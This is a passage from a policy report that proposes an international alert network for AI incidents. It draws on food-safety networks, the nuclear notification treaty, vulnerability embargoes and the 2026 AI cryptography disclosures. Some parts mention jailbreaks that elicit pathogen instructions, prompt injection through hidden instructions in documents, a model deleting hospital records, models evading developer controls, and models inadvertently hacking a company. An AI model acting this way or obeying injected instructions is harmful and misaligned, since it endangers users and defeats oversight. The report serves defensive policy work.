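| Europe | 146 | 31% | 42% | 68% |
| South-East Asia | 27 | 52% | 67% | 70% |
| Western Pacific | 125 | 46% | 56% | 72% |
| All | 459 | 45% | 55% | 69% |

Answers to INFOSAN's questions took seven days on average, while an alert can go from a RASFF contact point to every other member in three days. The comparison is a little unfair because INFOSAN's questions often required an investigation.

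Members acknowledged 28% of requests in 2011 and 91% in 2017. The share they answered varied between 59% and 78%, with no clear trend. Officials had apparently learned to acknowledge requests, but this did not make them more able or willing to provide the information. The study can't distinguish inability from unwillingness, because it counts a request as unanswered whether the ministry lacked a laboratory or was protecting an exporter.

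Savelli and colleagues list possible reasons for poor participation, including too few staff, legal limits, companies that won't cooperate, correspondence mostly in English, fear of harm to trade and tourism, and doubts about whether other countries will keep information confidential. The list came from the Secretariat's experience and an earlier review of evidence. Nobody had yet asked the members which reasons mattered most.

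Three of the study's four authors worked at WHO. *A mixed-method exploration into the experience of members* (Savelli and Mateus, 2019), a protocol for later research, states that Savelli had access to INFOSAN's internal website as a WHO employee. An outsider would have struggled to assemble these records. The study also reports unflattering figures about its authors' own network, which is some reason to trust it, though WHO staff may be slower to blame particular governments or the Secretariat.

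### Trust, experience and senior support

Savelli also led the 2021 review and drew on his time in INFOSAN's Secretariat to form its initial theory. The review examined 65 documents to identify what makes officials use networks like these. Three of its findings directly concern whether a state will send a warning.

Officials share more when they trust their counterparts to keep information confidential and to respond in proportion to the risk. A country that expects its neighbours to ban all its vegetables over one bad batch has good reason to run another test before sending an alert.

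After a 2011 *Listeria* outbreak in Switzerland linked to imported ham, investigators praised RASFF for exchanging information quickly. They would also have liked to share details of the bacteria, but there was no routine for this, so sharing them depended on the goodwill of the authorities involved.

Technical staff also need support from senior officials, or they may not feel entitled to tell a foreign government about a problem at home. During a long hepatitis A outbreak in several European countries in 2013 and 2014, administrative hurdles and poor communication delayed notifications. An AI network could reduce this problem by giving each contact point written authority to send an alert without a minister's signature.

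The evidence behind these findings is thin. Of the 65 documents, 29 were outbreak reports, 15 were commentaries and only six were research articles. The reviewers acknowledged that most of the evidence was anecdotal and came from investigators describing networks they had used. They searched only in English, and much of what they found was about Europe. The findings are plausible, but the review can't show how much trust matters compared with a legal duty, because the European countries in most of its examples had both.

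Experience in two other regions suggests that copying the software is not enough. Ten South-East Asian countries set up their own version of RASFF in 2007, and six Gulf states followed in 2015. The reviewers found no published reports of either network being used in an event. They thought the language limit and the newness of the networks might explain part of this, but they also thought the European system works partly because its members share a legal system and have similar levels of development. The countries in an AI network would have much less in common than the European members do.

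### The US withdrawal from WHO

The United States, the country most often involved in INFOSAN's events, formally left WHO on 22 January 2026. This did not necessarily end its place in INFOSAN, because FAO also runs the network and a country can belong to FAO without belonging to WHO. But INFOSAN's Secretariat works from WHO's headquarters in Geneva, so when it asks American officials about a recalled product, the request comes from an organisation their government has left. It is unclear whether they still answer as readily as before.

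An AI network would be far more vulnerable to a departure of this kind. INFOSAN handled about two-thirds of its events from 2011 to 2017 without US involvement. A network for frontier models that lost the United States would lose the home country of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The network's founders could at least follow INFOSAN in giving the hub more than one parent organisation, so that a government that quarrels with one of them could still take part.

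### Spanish cucumbers and Belgian eggs

In May 2011, a rare strain of *E. coli* began making people in northern Germany seriously ill. On 26 May, Hamburg's health authority announced that Spanish cucumbers were the source, and Germany sent an alert through RASFF. The laboratory had found dangerous *E. coli* on the cucumbers, but by 31 May further tests had shown that it was a different strain from the one infecting patients. The Commission lifted the alert on 1 June.

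The real source was fenugreek sprouts grown from Egyptian seed. About 4,000 people fell ill and about 800 developed a severe complication that can destroy the kidneys, according to the 2021 review. Spanish exporters estimated that they lost around €200 million a week while shoppers avoided their vegetables, and the EU later paid growers across Europe about €227 million in compensation.

The Commission's checklist could not have caught the mistake, because a notification can be complete and legible but still identify the wrong vegetable. RASFF spread the error within a day and corrected it within a week. Much of the damage probably came from Hamburg's public announcement, which the network did not control. But the case still gives governments two reasons for caution. An official who names the wrong product can ruin farmers in another country, and a government whose exports are wrongly blamed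 will trust the next alert less.

While officials wait for certainty, people remain exposed. The 2017 fipronil case shows how long that wait can last when the product comes from their own country. Farmers in the EU may not use fipronil, an insecticide, on animals kept for food. A Dutch cleaning company had used it against mites in poultry houses, and it got into the eggs.

Belgium's food safety agency learned of a possible problem on 2 June, when a company reported a test result. Belgium notified RASFF 48 days later, on 20 July. The agency said that prosecutors were investigating a suspected fraud and that secrecy rules had limited what it could disclose. By early September, the eggs or products made from them had reached 45 countries.

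Belgium and the Netherlands both came under suspicion. Belgium's agriculture minister accused the Dutch authorities of having known about fipronil in eggs since November 2016. The Dutch replied that they had received an anonymous tip about its use in poultry houses, but had no sign then that it was in eggs.

Belgium could partly defend its delay because most of the eggs contained too little fipronil to make anyone ill, so officials could doubt whether the risk was serious enough for an alert. But a less serious risk should still be reported in an information notification, and other countries needed to know that the eggs were illegal. Belgium held back for seven weeks even though RASFF was binding and had been running for nearly 40 years.

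At a meeting that September, EU ministers agreed to bring RASFF closer to the separate network for ordinary breaches. The 2019 regulation gave each country a single contact point for both, so an official who is unsure whether a case is a health risk or a legal breach reports to the same place. Confusion between the two networks is therefore a weaker excuse for failing to report. The change does not settle what happens when a prosecutor wants a case kept quiet, and an AI network would need a rule for that from the start. Prosecutors investigating the theft of a model's parameters would have strong reasons for secrecy, even though other governments would have equally strong reasons to want to know. A sensible rule would let the home state withhold the suspects' names and the method but require it to disclose that someone has the model.

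EU law also requires members to send a notification when they agree with a company that a product should stay off the market because of a serious risk, even if nobody issued an order, according to the European Commission. This rule would matter more for AI than for food, because a government that finds a fault in a frontier model is likely to call the provider and ask for a fix. Without such a rule, other countries would receive the fewest warnings about the providers that cooperate most.

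### The nuclear duty to notify

States created a similar duty for nuclear accidents after the Soviet Union did not at first report the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986. Other countries found out two days later, when monitors at a Swedish power station detected the fallout, and the Soviet Union confirmed the accident that evening. The duty is set out in the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which was in force by the end of October.

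A state that has an accident must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and give the time, exact place and nature of the accident. This duty applies to releases that may cross a border and could matter for radiological safety in another state. Once notified, the IAEA informs its members and any other state that may be affected. As in RASFF, each country names a contact point available at all hours.

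The convention is encouraging for AI in one respect, because the United States, the Soviet Union and China all joined it during the Cold War. These rivals accepted a duty to warn one another when each could be the next victim. The convention also took five months to negotiate, which suggests that governments can move quickly after a disaster, but it would be better to agree on AI alerts before one happens.

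But the convention sets no penalty for failing to notify other states, and the state that has the accident judges whether the duty applies. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium-106 at levels too low to harm anyone there. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals. Russia's nuclear company denied that any of its plants was responsible, and no government has accepted responsibility for the release. The duty to notify may not have applied, because the levels abroad were so low.

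Europeans knew about the ruthenium anyway, because radioactive dust reaches detectors in neighbouring countries whether or not the source country reports it. Some AI faults can also be detected from abroad. For example, anyone with access to a model can test whether it gives dangerous instructions. Other incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model evading its developer's controls during internal work, would leave no trace outside the company. Other governments would depend almost entirely on the provider and its home state to learn of them.

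### Two home states and one rivalry

Food regulators keep sending warnings because they need each other's. That mutual need would be weak among AI regulators, because most frontier providers are American or Chinese. A Chilean AI regulator that received 30 warnings a year from Washington might have only one to offer in return, so threatening to withhold it would have little effect.

The American and Chinese governments also see AI as a matter of national power, so reporting a flaw in an AI model can carry a security risk that reporting contaminated infant formula does not. If the US reported that a leading American model had a flaw that let outsiders take control of it, the notice would help China's regulator protect users, but it might help China's intelligence services even more. The same would be true of a Chinese notice to the US about a Chinese model.

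Each government may also suspect that the other's alerts are really trade policy. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, reported that agents built on a DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than leading US models to follow malicious instructions. An alert network should carry findings like this, but the US commerce secretary used the announcement to warn against relying on foreign AI. A Chinese official could therefore easily dismiss the result as advertising, and a Brazilian official might not know whom to believe.

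A food authority can settle such doubts by testing the product. Several governments also test AI models' capabilities themselves, so Just Security somewhat overstates the problem when it says that no credible mechanism exists to verify claims about a model's capabilities, training or safety measures. But it is largely right about what happens inside a company. RASFF's 2016 handbook told authorities to assess the reliability of companies' own results and to take special care with unaccredited laboratories. An AI regulator following this advice would find few accredited laboratories to compare the company's results with.

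INFOSAN's validation rule would therefore provide less assurance for AI incidents than it does for food. If the provider in the hospital case told the US regulator that a faulty update caused the deletions and that it had fixed the problem, the regulator would need to read the company's records or reproduce the fault to check this. Otherwise, "validated" would mean only that the company had said so. The Portuguese regulator could confirm that the files were deleted, but not what caused the deletion.

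An AI notification should show where each claim comes from and whether anyone has checked it. It could mark the deletions as confirmed by Portugal, the faulty update as reported by the provider, and the fix as untested. A hospital in Chile could then keep the model away from its records until somebody had tested the fix. RASFF's news notifications, which carry unverified information, are a precedent for sending a warning before every claim is confirmed.

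The home state should be able to comment on an alert but not veto it. In the formula case, Italy opened the notification about a Dutch factory. An AI network could give the home state 24 hours to add the provider's account, then relay the warning with or without it. Hamburg's mistake is a reason to allow that time, but Belgium's seven weeks are a reason not to allow more.

### Candidates for the hub

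The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent to the Commission in RASFF. It already receives serious incident reports from providers of the most capable models, wherever those providers are based, and it can demand documents and test models. It could soon act as the hub for EU countries if EU law required it to relay what it learns.

The AI Office would be a less natural hub for the world. The United States and China are unlikely to send sensitive reports to a foreign office that supervises their companies. The Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In food safety, national authorities impose most of the penalties, so companies have less to fear from the hub. The AI Office would need to firmly separate the staff who relay foreign warnings from the staff who build cases, and foreign governments would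 have to trust that separation.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has the technical skills. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its founding members were the EU and nine countries, including the United States. The institutes have tested models together, the kind of shared experience that the 2021 review associates with trust.

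However, most of the institutes are not regulators. They test models largely with the providers' agreement and can't order a company to report an incident or correct a fault. China was not a founding member. The new name also suggests that the members see their common work as the science of testing. An emergency service would need a different mandate, a permanent staff and someone on call at weekends.

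A United Nations body could include China and the many countries that use frontier models but don't develop them. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI, and it appointed the members in February 2026 over US opposition. The panel summarises evidence for governments and has no role in relaying incidents. A new UN hub would take years to negotiate, and INFOSAN's reply rates suggest how often members of a universal, voluntary network would respond. The hub would still give a regulator in Kenya or Peru a place to receive warnings, which no arrangement among the leading AI states would guarantee.

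Just Security's proposed rapid response network is meant to avoid the delay. It would link the institutes of the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, India and Canada with a Chinese counterpart. Binding commitments would give each institute one or two days to tell the others what it knew about any harm that spread between countries. Governments would also sign notification agreements, comparable to nuclear hotlines, that oblige regulators to respond as far as their national laws allow. The proposal needs no new treaty organisation, and its supporters think the agreements could operate within months.

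The time limit is realistic, since RASFF members work to a similar one. It is more doubtful that the duties could be binding. RASFF's duties are binding because the Commission can take a member state to the EU's Court of Justice, and nobody could do that to the United States or China. An institute also can't commit its government to disclose a theft that the intelligence services want to keep secret. Because the network would start with harm that has crossed a border, it would also miss dangerous faults that nobody has yet exploited.

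Agreements between pairs of governments would be easier to sign than a treaty but awkward to operate. Eight members would need 28 agreements, with different definitions and forms, whereas a hub would need only eight connections. But a single agreement between the United States and China would cover most frontier providers. It could begin with incidents that both governments would want to know about and that reveal little about either's technology, such as a criminal group using models from both countries to attack hospitals. Officials would then have used the channel a few times before either side had to report something embarrassing.

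## Deciding who may see an alert

A regulator that sends an alert has to decide who can read which parts of it. RASFF is fairly open, because shoppers need to know which food to avoid. An AI network would need to restrict access more, because a full description of some faults would help people exploit them.

### RASFF's secrecy rule

Article 50 of Regulation 178/2002 created the rapid alert system, RASFF, and Article 52 deals with secrecy. Information about a risk to health is generally public. If a laboratory finds *Salmonella* in chocolate, for example, people can learn what the product is, what is wrong with it and what the authorities have done.

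The file may also contain professional secrets, such as the recipe or the names of a wholesaler's customers. Members must stop their staff from disclosing these, but only "in duly justified cases", so a manufacturer can't keep everything secret just by marking its letters confidential. Authorities must disclose even a justified secret if people need it to protect their health. For example, if the recipe included peanuts that the label didn't mention, the authorities would have to publish that fact.

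Although the customers' names are confidential, officials can send them to any authority that needs them to find the chocolate or enforce the law. That authority must then protect the names in the same way. AI regulators would benefit from a similarly clear rule. Without one, an official who holds a provider's confidential report may have to consult a lawyer before warning a colleague abroad.

### What members and the public can see

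Under the European Commission's 2019 regulation, access to a notification depends on its type. The countries concerned are those that sent the notification, received it or were asked for help with it.

| Notification | Countries concerned | Other members | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert, information or border rejection | Everything | Everything | Summary |
| News | Everything | Everything | No summary |
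| Breach without a health risk | Everything | Authority in charge, description of the breach, any suspected risk | Summary |
| Suspected fraud | Everything, but only for fraud contact points | Nothing | No summary |

The Commission can read every alert. For an ordinary breach, other members see enough to notice a danger that the first country missed, but they do not see which company was responsible.

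Fraud files are the most restricted because they may mention police or court investigations. But a fraud contact point that learns of a health risk must tell its RASFF colleagues without undue delay. If this rule had existed during the 2017 fipronil scandal, Belgian investigators could have kept their suspects' names secret while a warning about the eggs went out through RASFF.

The public summary can include the product, the risk, the country of origin, the countries that received the product and the measures taken. It does not include the company's name or the brand. In December 2025, a parent who searched the public database could learn that infant formula from the Netherlands was under suspicion, but needed a national recall notice to identify the tin.

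This kind of anonymity would fail for frontier models. Thousands of companies make chocolate, but so few make frontier models that readers could often guess the provider from its country and the type of fault. An AI network would have to name the provider or describe the hazard so vaguely that the summary would be of little use.

AI files would also contain much more private information than food files. In the invented Warsaw case, the Polish regulator would hold three weeks of a dead man's conversations with a chatbot. RASFF can store personal data for up to ten years after a notification closes, which is reasonable for a factory manager's name but hard to justify for transcripts like these. Most members would need only a description of how the model behaved.

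### The condition for outside countries

Countries outside the EU can join RASFF only through a reciprocal agreement with confidentiality measures equivalent to the EU's. A country that has not joined is told only about products it made or received. The Commission must tell it about health risks involving those products, but may choose whether to report fraud and ordinary breaches. Britain lost its full access when it left the EU's single market, despite its well-equipped laboratories and decades of cooperation.

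For reciprocity, it would make more sense for an AI network to require every member to share whatever it finds. The network could hardly require members to send similar numbers of alerts, because Chile would never send as many as the United States.

A government could keep an alert secret and still use the flaw it describes for spying, so equivalent confidentiality would not be enough. Members of an AI agreement would also have to promise to use alerts only to protect people, and other members would struggle to check whether a government was keeping that promise.

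National secrecy laws may also restrict the sharing of alerts. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to report flaws in their software and network equipment to the government within two days. The rules also bar anyone from giving details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the rules cover jailbreaks, a researcher in Shanghai who found one in an American model could warn its provider but not the French regulator.

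### Whether AI alerts are really more dangerous to publish

Food alerts are not always safe to publish, and AI alerts are not always dangerous.

Publicity about food tampering can spread the method if it is simple enough to copy from the news alone. In September 2018, people in Australia found sewing needles in strawberries. After heavy news coverage, the authorities received 186 reports from around the country, and the food regulator thought most were hoaxes or the work of copycats.

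Many AI alerts would be harmless to publish. If a model deletes hospital records whenever it has permission, every hospital should know at once so that staff can remove the permission, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from the alert. But if an outsider could trigger the deletion by emailing the hospital a document with hidden instructions, regulators should send out the general advice and keep the wording of those instructions secret.

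Companies also make some incidents public themselves. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI released a report in August 2026 on how its models had inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

Access to each detail in an alert should depend on who can use it. Hospital staff can use the advice about permissions, so it should be public. The provider needs the exact wording of a jailbreak to correct the model, but ordinary users can do nothing useful with it. Food officials seldom have to divide an alert, because the details that help an inspector find a bad batch also help a shopper avoid it.

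### Embargoes and sharing labels

Computer security researchers have dealt with this problem for decades. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately and agrees to an embargo, a fixed period of silence. The maker fixes the flaw, and both sides publish once users can install the fix. Without a time limit, the maker would have little reason to hurry. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The CERT Coordination Center, a US clearing house for such reports, normally allows 45.

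Many security teams also label their messages under the Traffic Light Protocol. Recipients may not share a "red" message with anyone else. They may share an "amber" message with people in their own organisation and its clients who need it, a "green" one with the wider security community, and a "clear" one with anyone. The system relies on trust, since recipients can still forward an email whatever its label. An AI network could label each field of a notification separately, so that a health ministry could forward the safety advice without the jailbreak.

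Embargoes can also keep information from people who need it. In June 2017, Google researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Meltdown and Spectre, two sets of flaws affecting most modern processors. The companies planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but leaks forced them to publish six days early. Intel had warned some large customers, reportedly including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government, whose cybersecurity officials found out from the news.

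AI embargoes could often be shorter than 90 days. Attackers study software patches to find the flaws they fix, then attack users who haven't installed them. A provider that runs a model on its own computers can fix it for everyone without releasing a patch for attackers to study. But there is no date by which all copies of an open-weight model will be safe, so regulators would eventually have to either publish a flaw that attackers could still exploit or keep secret a flaw that anyone with a copy could rediscover.

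The risk of a leak also grows with the number of recipients. Suppose, for illustration, that each country independently has a 1% chance of leaking a given alert. The chance of a leak is then about 5% if five countries receive it, 27% for RASFF's 31 countries, and 85% for the 189 in INFOSAN. The wording of a dangerous jailbreak therefore shouldn't go to every contact point, even if all of them are fairly careful.

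Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024, a national security team that receives a report of an actively exploited software flaw must normally pass it to its counterparts without delay, but in exceptional cases the team can hold it back for as long as strictly necessary. AI regulators could copy this exception, preferably with a maximum number of days.

### Secrecy and immunity in the AI laws

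The EU AI Act already allows much of the sharing that a network would need. Article 78 requires authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, but still lets them exchange information and issue warnings. The Commission and member states can also give confidential information to regulators outside the EU that have signed suitable confidentiality agreements. The AI Office could therefore send a provider's incident report to a Chilean regulator under such an agreement, but it has no duty to.

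California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so journalists and competitors can't obtain them by request. Before passing a report to another US authority, officials must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Since the law doesn't mention foreign regulators, a warning to one would probably have to go through the federal government.

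Immunity is a separate issue from confidentiality, because a company may fear a lawsuit or fine based on its own report more than it fears publicity. Reporting an incident does not shield a company from victims' lawsuits in the EU or California. A 2022 US law on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure gives companies more protection. Courts may not admit a company's report as evidence, and regulators generally may not penalise the company using information they learn solely from the report. The law does not protect the company's ordinary records of the attack, so victims can still try to prove their case. This would be a sensible model for AI, since companies would gain nothing by staying silent but would still be responsible for the incidents they report.

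The companies' own agreement to share information about faults and threats, which Amazon and Microsoft have also signed, is narrower. A recipient may use the information only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety or security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Governments could similarly restrict how alerts are used.

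According to the Frontier Model Forum, the first year of sharing led to concrete safety improvements at member companies. Its brief gives no figures or examples, so it is hard to tell how large the improvements were. Government agencies are not yet part of the arrangement, and neither are xAI or any Chinese provider.

The forum warns that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage, and recommends that sharing not trigger a duty to report to the government. The concern is reasonable, but regulators still need to hear about serious faults. A better rule would make the duty depend only on the incident, so that telling a competitor would neither create the duty nor fulfil it.

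### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The models had not malfunctioned and nobody had been harmed, so the AI laws probably didn't require a report. The companies told the US government anyway, and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when.

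Some others found out before the public did. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. According to Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which handles a large share of web traffic, said his company had been briefed but couldn't give all the details yet.

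Three US agencies gave the first public warning on 2 December, announcing that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of the three, the National Security Agency (NSA), both protects US government communications and breaks foreign codes. It separately urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to replace their encryption faster.

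By 5 December the public knew that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The companies also said that the new US "post-quantum" standards, designed to resist future quantum computers, were unaffected and that everyone should switch to them sooner. The companies brought their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. They did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give the exact dates of the discoveries.

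Without those dates, outsiders can't measure the delays as they can in the infant formula case. A Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, offers one clue. Its anonymous sources said that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, and one said that Anthropic's pause began in October. If the discovery caused the pause, the NSA knew about the discovery at least a month before warning the public.

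The names of the algorithms were hard to keep secret. The NSA's guidance told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies use widely. Within a day, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a major cryptographic software library, inferred from the guidance that the common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had believed. According to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the well-known security writer Bruce Schneier added that a reliable source had told him one of these curves was broken. Neither man had official confirmation. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that other experts were still saying on 3 December that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption.

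When officials tell people what to stop using, they also hint at where the flaw is. They can still conceal how to exploit it, but the hint alone may save an attacker with a capable model a lot of searching.

Some of the confusion was avoidable. On 30 November, Anthropic published unrelated results about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. When the NSA issued its warning two days later, reporters couldn't tell whether it concerned the same research, and a British official had to explain the next day that it did not. RASFF gives every notification a reference number. Separate public numbers for the two findings would have distinguished them without revealing anything useful to an attacker.

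Anthropic handled the lattice results much more openly. It shared them with outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later, on the same day as the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The group found that, against the current standards, the new attack needed vastly more computation than attacks already known. In July, Anthropic had also published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature method, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). That attack affected no system in use. Anthropic thus published methods that nobody could use to do damage and withheld those that put real systems at risk, which is defensible.

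It is harder to say who should have known in between. Soghoian criticises the secrecy because people who could explain the danger had, as he understands it, promised not to, while everyone else relied on rumours. He fears that replacing encryption in a rush would cost more than a planned replacement and take important systems offline. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and he wants NIST, the civilian standards agency, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, whose 21 members advise on how to disclose a break, could have supplied some of those experts.

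The best argument for secrecy is that nobody can patch a weakness in the underlying mathematics. A 90-day embargo starting on 5 December would end on 5 March 2027, possibly months before Anthropic and OpenAI finish their own switch. Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030, so publishing the methods in March 2027 would leave many systems exposed. But the secret may not last until 2030, because, as Anthropic and OpenAI acknowledge, laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research.

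A reasonable compromise would have been to give every trusted national cyber agency the names of the algorithms and share the methods with a much smaller group. An agency needs the names to decide which systems to replace first. A banking regulator in Brazil with only the general warning must treat all older encryption as equally urgent or wait for more information. British officials could at least confirm that the discovery was new and valid. The number of other governments that received enough information to do the same is not public.

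The NSA's role would also be a problem for an international network. According to The Jerusalem Post, the agency is considering a requirement that it see significant findings first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to decide "who sees what when". A foreign regulator might wonder whether a flaw it reported to Washington would reach the NSA's codebreakers before it reached the provider. The 2021 review of food networks found that officials share more when they trust the recipient, so the American and Chinese contact points would need to sit outside their countries' intelligence services.

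### A sample alert

The notification about the jailbreak from Lyon, which makes models from five US and Chinese companies explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, needs all three levels of access. The table shows how the French regulator might fill it in, with invented entries.

| Field | Entry | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Reference and type | AI-2027-014, alert notification | Public |
| Risk | Users can get round safeguards against biological misuse in several models | Public |
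| Notifying country | France | Public |
| Status | Two of five providers have corrected their models | Public |
| Advice | Users need to do nothing; companies running their own copies of any model should contact their regulator | Public |
| Models and versions | Names of the five models, with the date of each test | Members |
| Test results | Worked in 3% to 20% of attempts, depending on the model | Members |
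| What is uncertain | A biologist has checked the answers from two models only | Members |
| Action requested | United States and China to contact the providers; others to watch for similar reports | Members |
| Wording of the jailbreak | Full text | Restricted |
| Models' answers | Full text | Restricted, biosecurity specialists only |
| Finder | Researcher's name and contact details | Restricted |

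RASFF's rule for fraud files would work for the restricted fields. They would be visible to France, as the sender, and to the United States and China, which have to act. Each provider would receive the wording from its home state but would not need to see its competitors' results. Another member could ask for the wording if it had a laboratory that could test more models, and the hub would record who opened it. Even these laboratories would not need the models' answers, which might contain working instructions.

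The names of the models would become public once all five providers had corrected them or after 30 days, whichever came first. The wording should stay restricted for longer because it might work on untested models.

If the jailbreak also worked on an open-weight model, France should publish that model's name straight away, because there would be no correction to wait for. Some people would try to attack the model, but hospitals and companies that run their own copies would need to know it was affected before they could add a filter or switch to another model.

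## Tracing where the hazard has gone

Officials who receive the French alert about the Lyon jailbreak will want to know which products in their own countries use the affected models. Food authorities answer such questions from records that companies must keep by law. The AI industry has better records than the food trade in some places and none in others.

### Following a food batch

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 178/2002* (2002) defines traceability as the ability to follow a food or ingredient through all stages of production, processing and distribution. Under Article 18, every food business must be able to name its suppliers and the businesses it has supplied, and must give authorities this information on demand. It does not have to know about companies further up or down the chain. Producers also mark their goods with lot numbers, each covering a batch made under practically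 the same conditions.

Suppose a Spanish company sells a 1,000 kg lot of paprika, numbered P-31, to three factories.

| Factory | Paprika bought | Lots made with it | Business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisp maker, Belgium | 350 kg | 2 | 1 supermarket chain |
| Sausage maker, Germany | 400 kg | 4 | 2 wholesalers |
| Soup maker, Poland | 250 kg | Not recorded | 5 distributors |

A Dutch inspector finds *Salmonella* in a bag of crisps. The lot number on the bag leads back to the Belgian factory, which names its suppliers of potatoes, oil and paprika, and tests on its stored samples point to the paprika. Spanish officials then ask the paprika company who else bought P-31, and the authorities trace it forward through the German and Polish factories to their seven customers. The Belgian factory could not have warned the Polish one, because neither knew that the other used the same paprika.

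If any food in a batch is unsafe, EU law presumes that the whole batch is unsafe unless a detailed assessment finds no evidence that the rest is unsafe. Officials therefore don't have to test every bag.

The Polish factory has a harder problem. Article 18 does not expressly require a factory to record which lot of an ingredient went into which lot of its product. If the factory tipped P-31 into a bin with older paprika and used the bin for 20 days, making three lots of soup a day, it would have to treat all 60 lots as suspect. Better records might have reduced that to four or five.

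The trail normally ends at the shop, because Article 18 covers sales to other businesses but not to shoppers. Records can also be false. *Added water in fish and traceability key concerns in Europe* (Whitworth, 2026) lists traceability problems among the suspected frauds that European countries reported in April 2026. The European Commission treats tampering with records as one of its three main categories of suspected food fraud.

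### Genetic fingerprints and TraceMap

Company records are useful once officials know which product to trace, but in many outbreaks officials start with sick people who can't remember what they ate two weeks ago. PulseNet, which began in the United States in 1996, can connect these patients to each other and to a food. If *Salmonella* samples from patients in Vienna and Toronto differ at only a few points in their DNA, the two infections probably have a common source, even if no invoice connects them.

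The European Commission describes an outbreak of *Salmonella* Strathcona in which genetic typing of this kind was essential. More than 400 people fell ill between 2023 and 2025, mostly in Italy, Germany and Austria, but also in the United Kingdom, Canada and the United States. Investigators traced the outbreak to small tomatoes from Sicily and found the bacterium in irrigation water at one producer. They also linked it to cases as far back as 2011, for which most shops would no longer have delivery notes.

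A genetic match doesn't identify the food, so investigators still need interviews and purchase records. The method also needs bacteria to compare, so it would have been less useful in the infant formula case, where the hazard was a toxin rather than the bacteria themselves.

The Commission's TraceMap software speeds up work on paper records. The Commission launched it for national authorities on 10 March 2026 (Iraola Iribarren, 2026, *The European Union launches new AI tool to boost food safety controls*). In the presentation *TraceMap*, Siegener (2026), an investigator at the Commission, explained why the existing databases were inadequate on their own. RASFF's platform records hazards, but much of its information is in free text and images. TRACES, the EU's database of trade certificates, records the movement of goods but does not link them to hazards. TraceMap uses AI to read the documents,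 combines the two sources and maps the companies involved. Investigators can search and correct the map.

More than 90 countries use TRACES, according to the European Commission, so TraceMap can extend well beyond Europe. But most ordinary food moving between EU countries needs no certificate, and the map can't show a sale that nobody entered in either database.

Siegener lists a reduction in investigation time "from weeks to hours/days" among TraceMap's advantages, but the presentation includes no timed comparison. The best evidence so far is the pilot during the infant formula recalls. Food Safety Magazine's *EU Launches AI Traceability Platform to Strengthen Detection of Food Fraud* (2026) reports that the pilot helped identify affected products, but it is unclear how much longer investigators would have needed without TraceMap.

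An AI hub could easily buy similar software, but it would have no equivalent of TRACES to connect to its alerts, because companies do not file a certificate when a model enters a country.

### What counts as a batch

A food batch is a group of goods likely to share a fault because they were made together. In AI, which systems are likely to share a fault depends on where the fault is.

| Location of the fault | Who is affected | What could serve as a lot number |
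|---|---|---|
| Model version | Everyone using that version | Dated version name |
| System prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model | Users of one product | Version of the prompt and its dates of use |
| Fine-tune, a model that someone has trained further for a particular purpose | Users of the adapted model | Its name and that of its parent |
| Training dataset | Users of every model trained on it | Name and release of the dataset |
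| Software component | Users of every product containing it, whatever the model | Name and version of the component |

A fault may be confined to one company's product or shared by models from several developers. In May 2025, xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt after the chatbot began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Companies that used the same model with their own system prompts probably had nothing to correct. In December 2023, researchers at Stanford found that LAION-5B, a public dataset, contained links to child abuse images. Several developers had used parts of it to train image generators, so the fault could affect models with different names and owners.

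The regulator investigating the deleted records in Portugal would not know at first which row of the table applied, because the fault might lie in the model or in the software that let it issue commands to the hospital's database. The first alert should therefore identify every part of the system the hospital was using. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026), a study of how to recognise related models, uses the term "model instance" for a model together with the configuration through which people use it. The model instance would be a better unit for an alert than the model's name alone.

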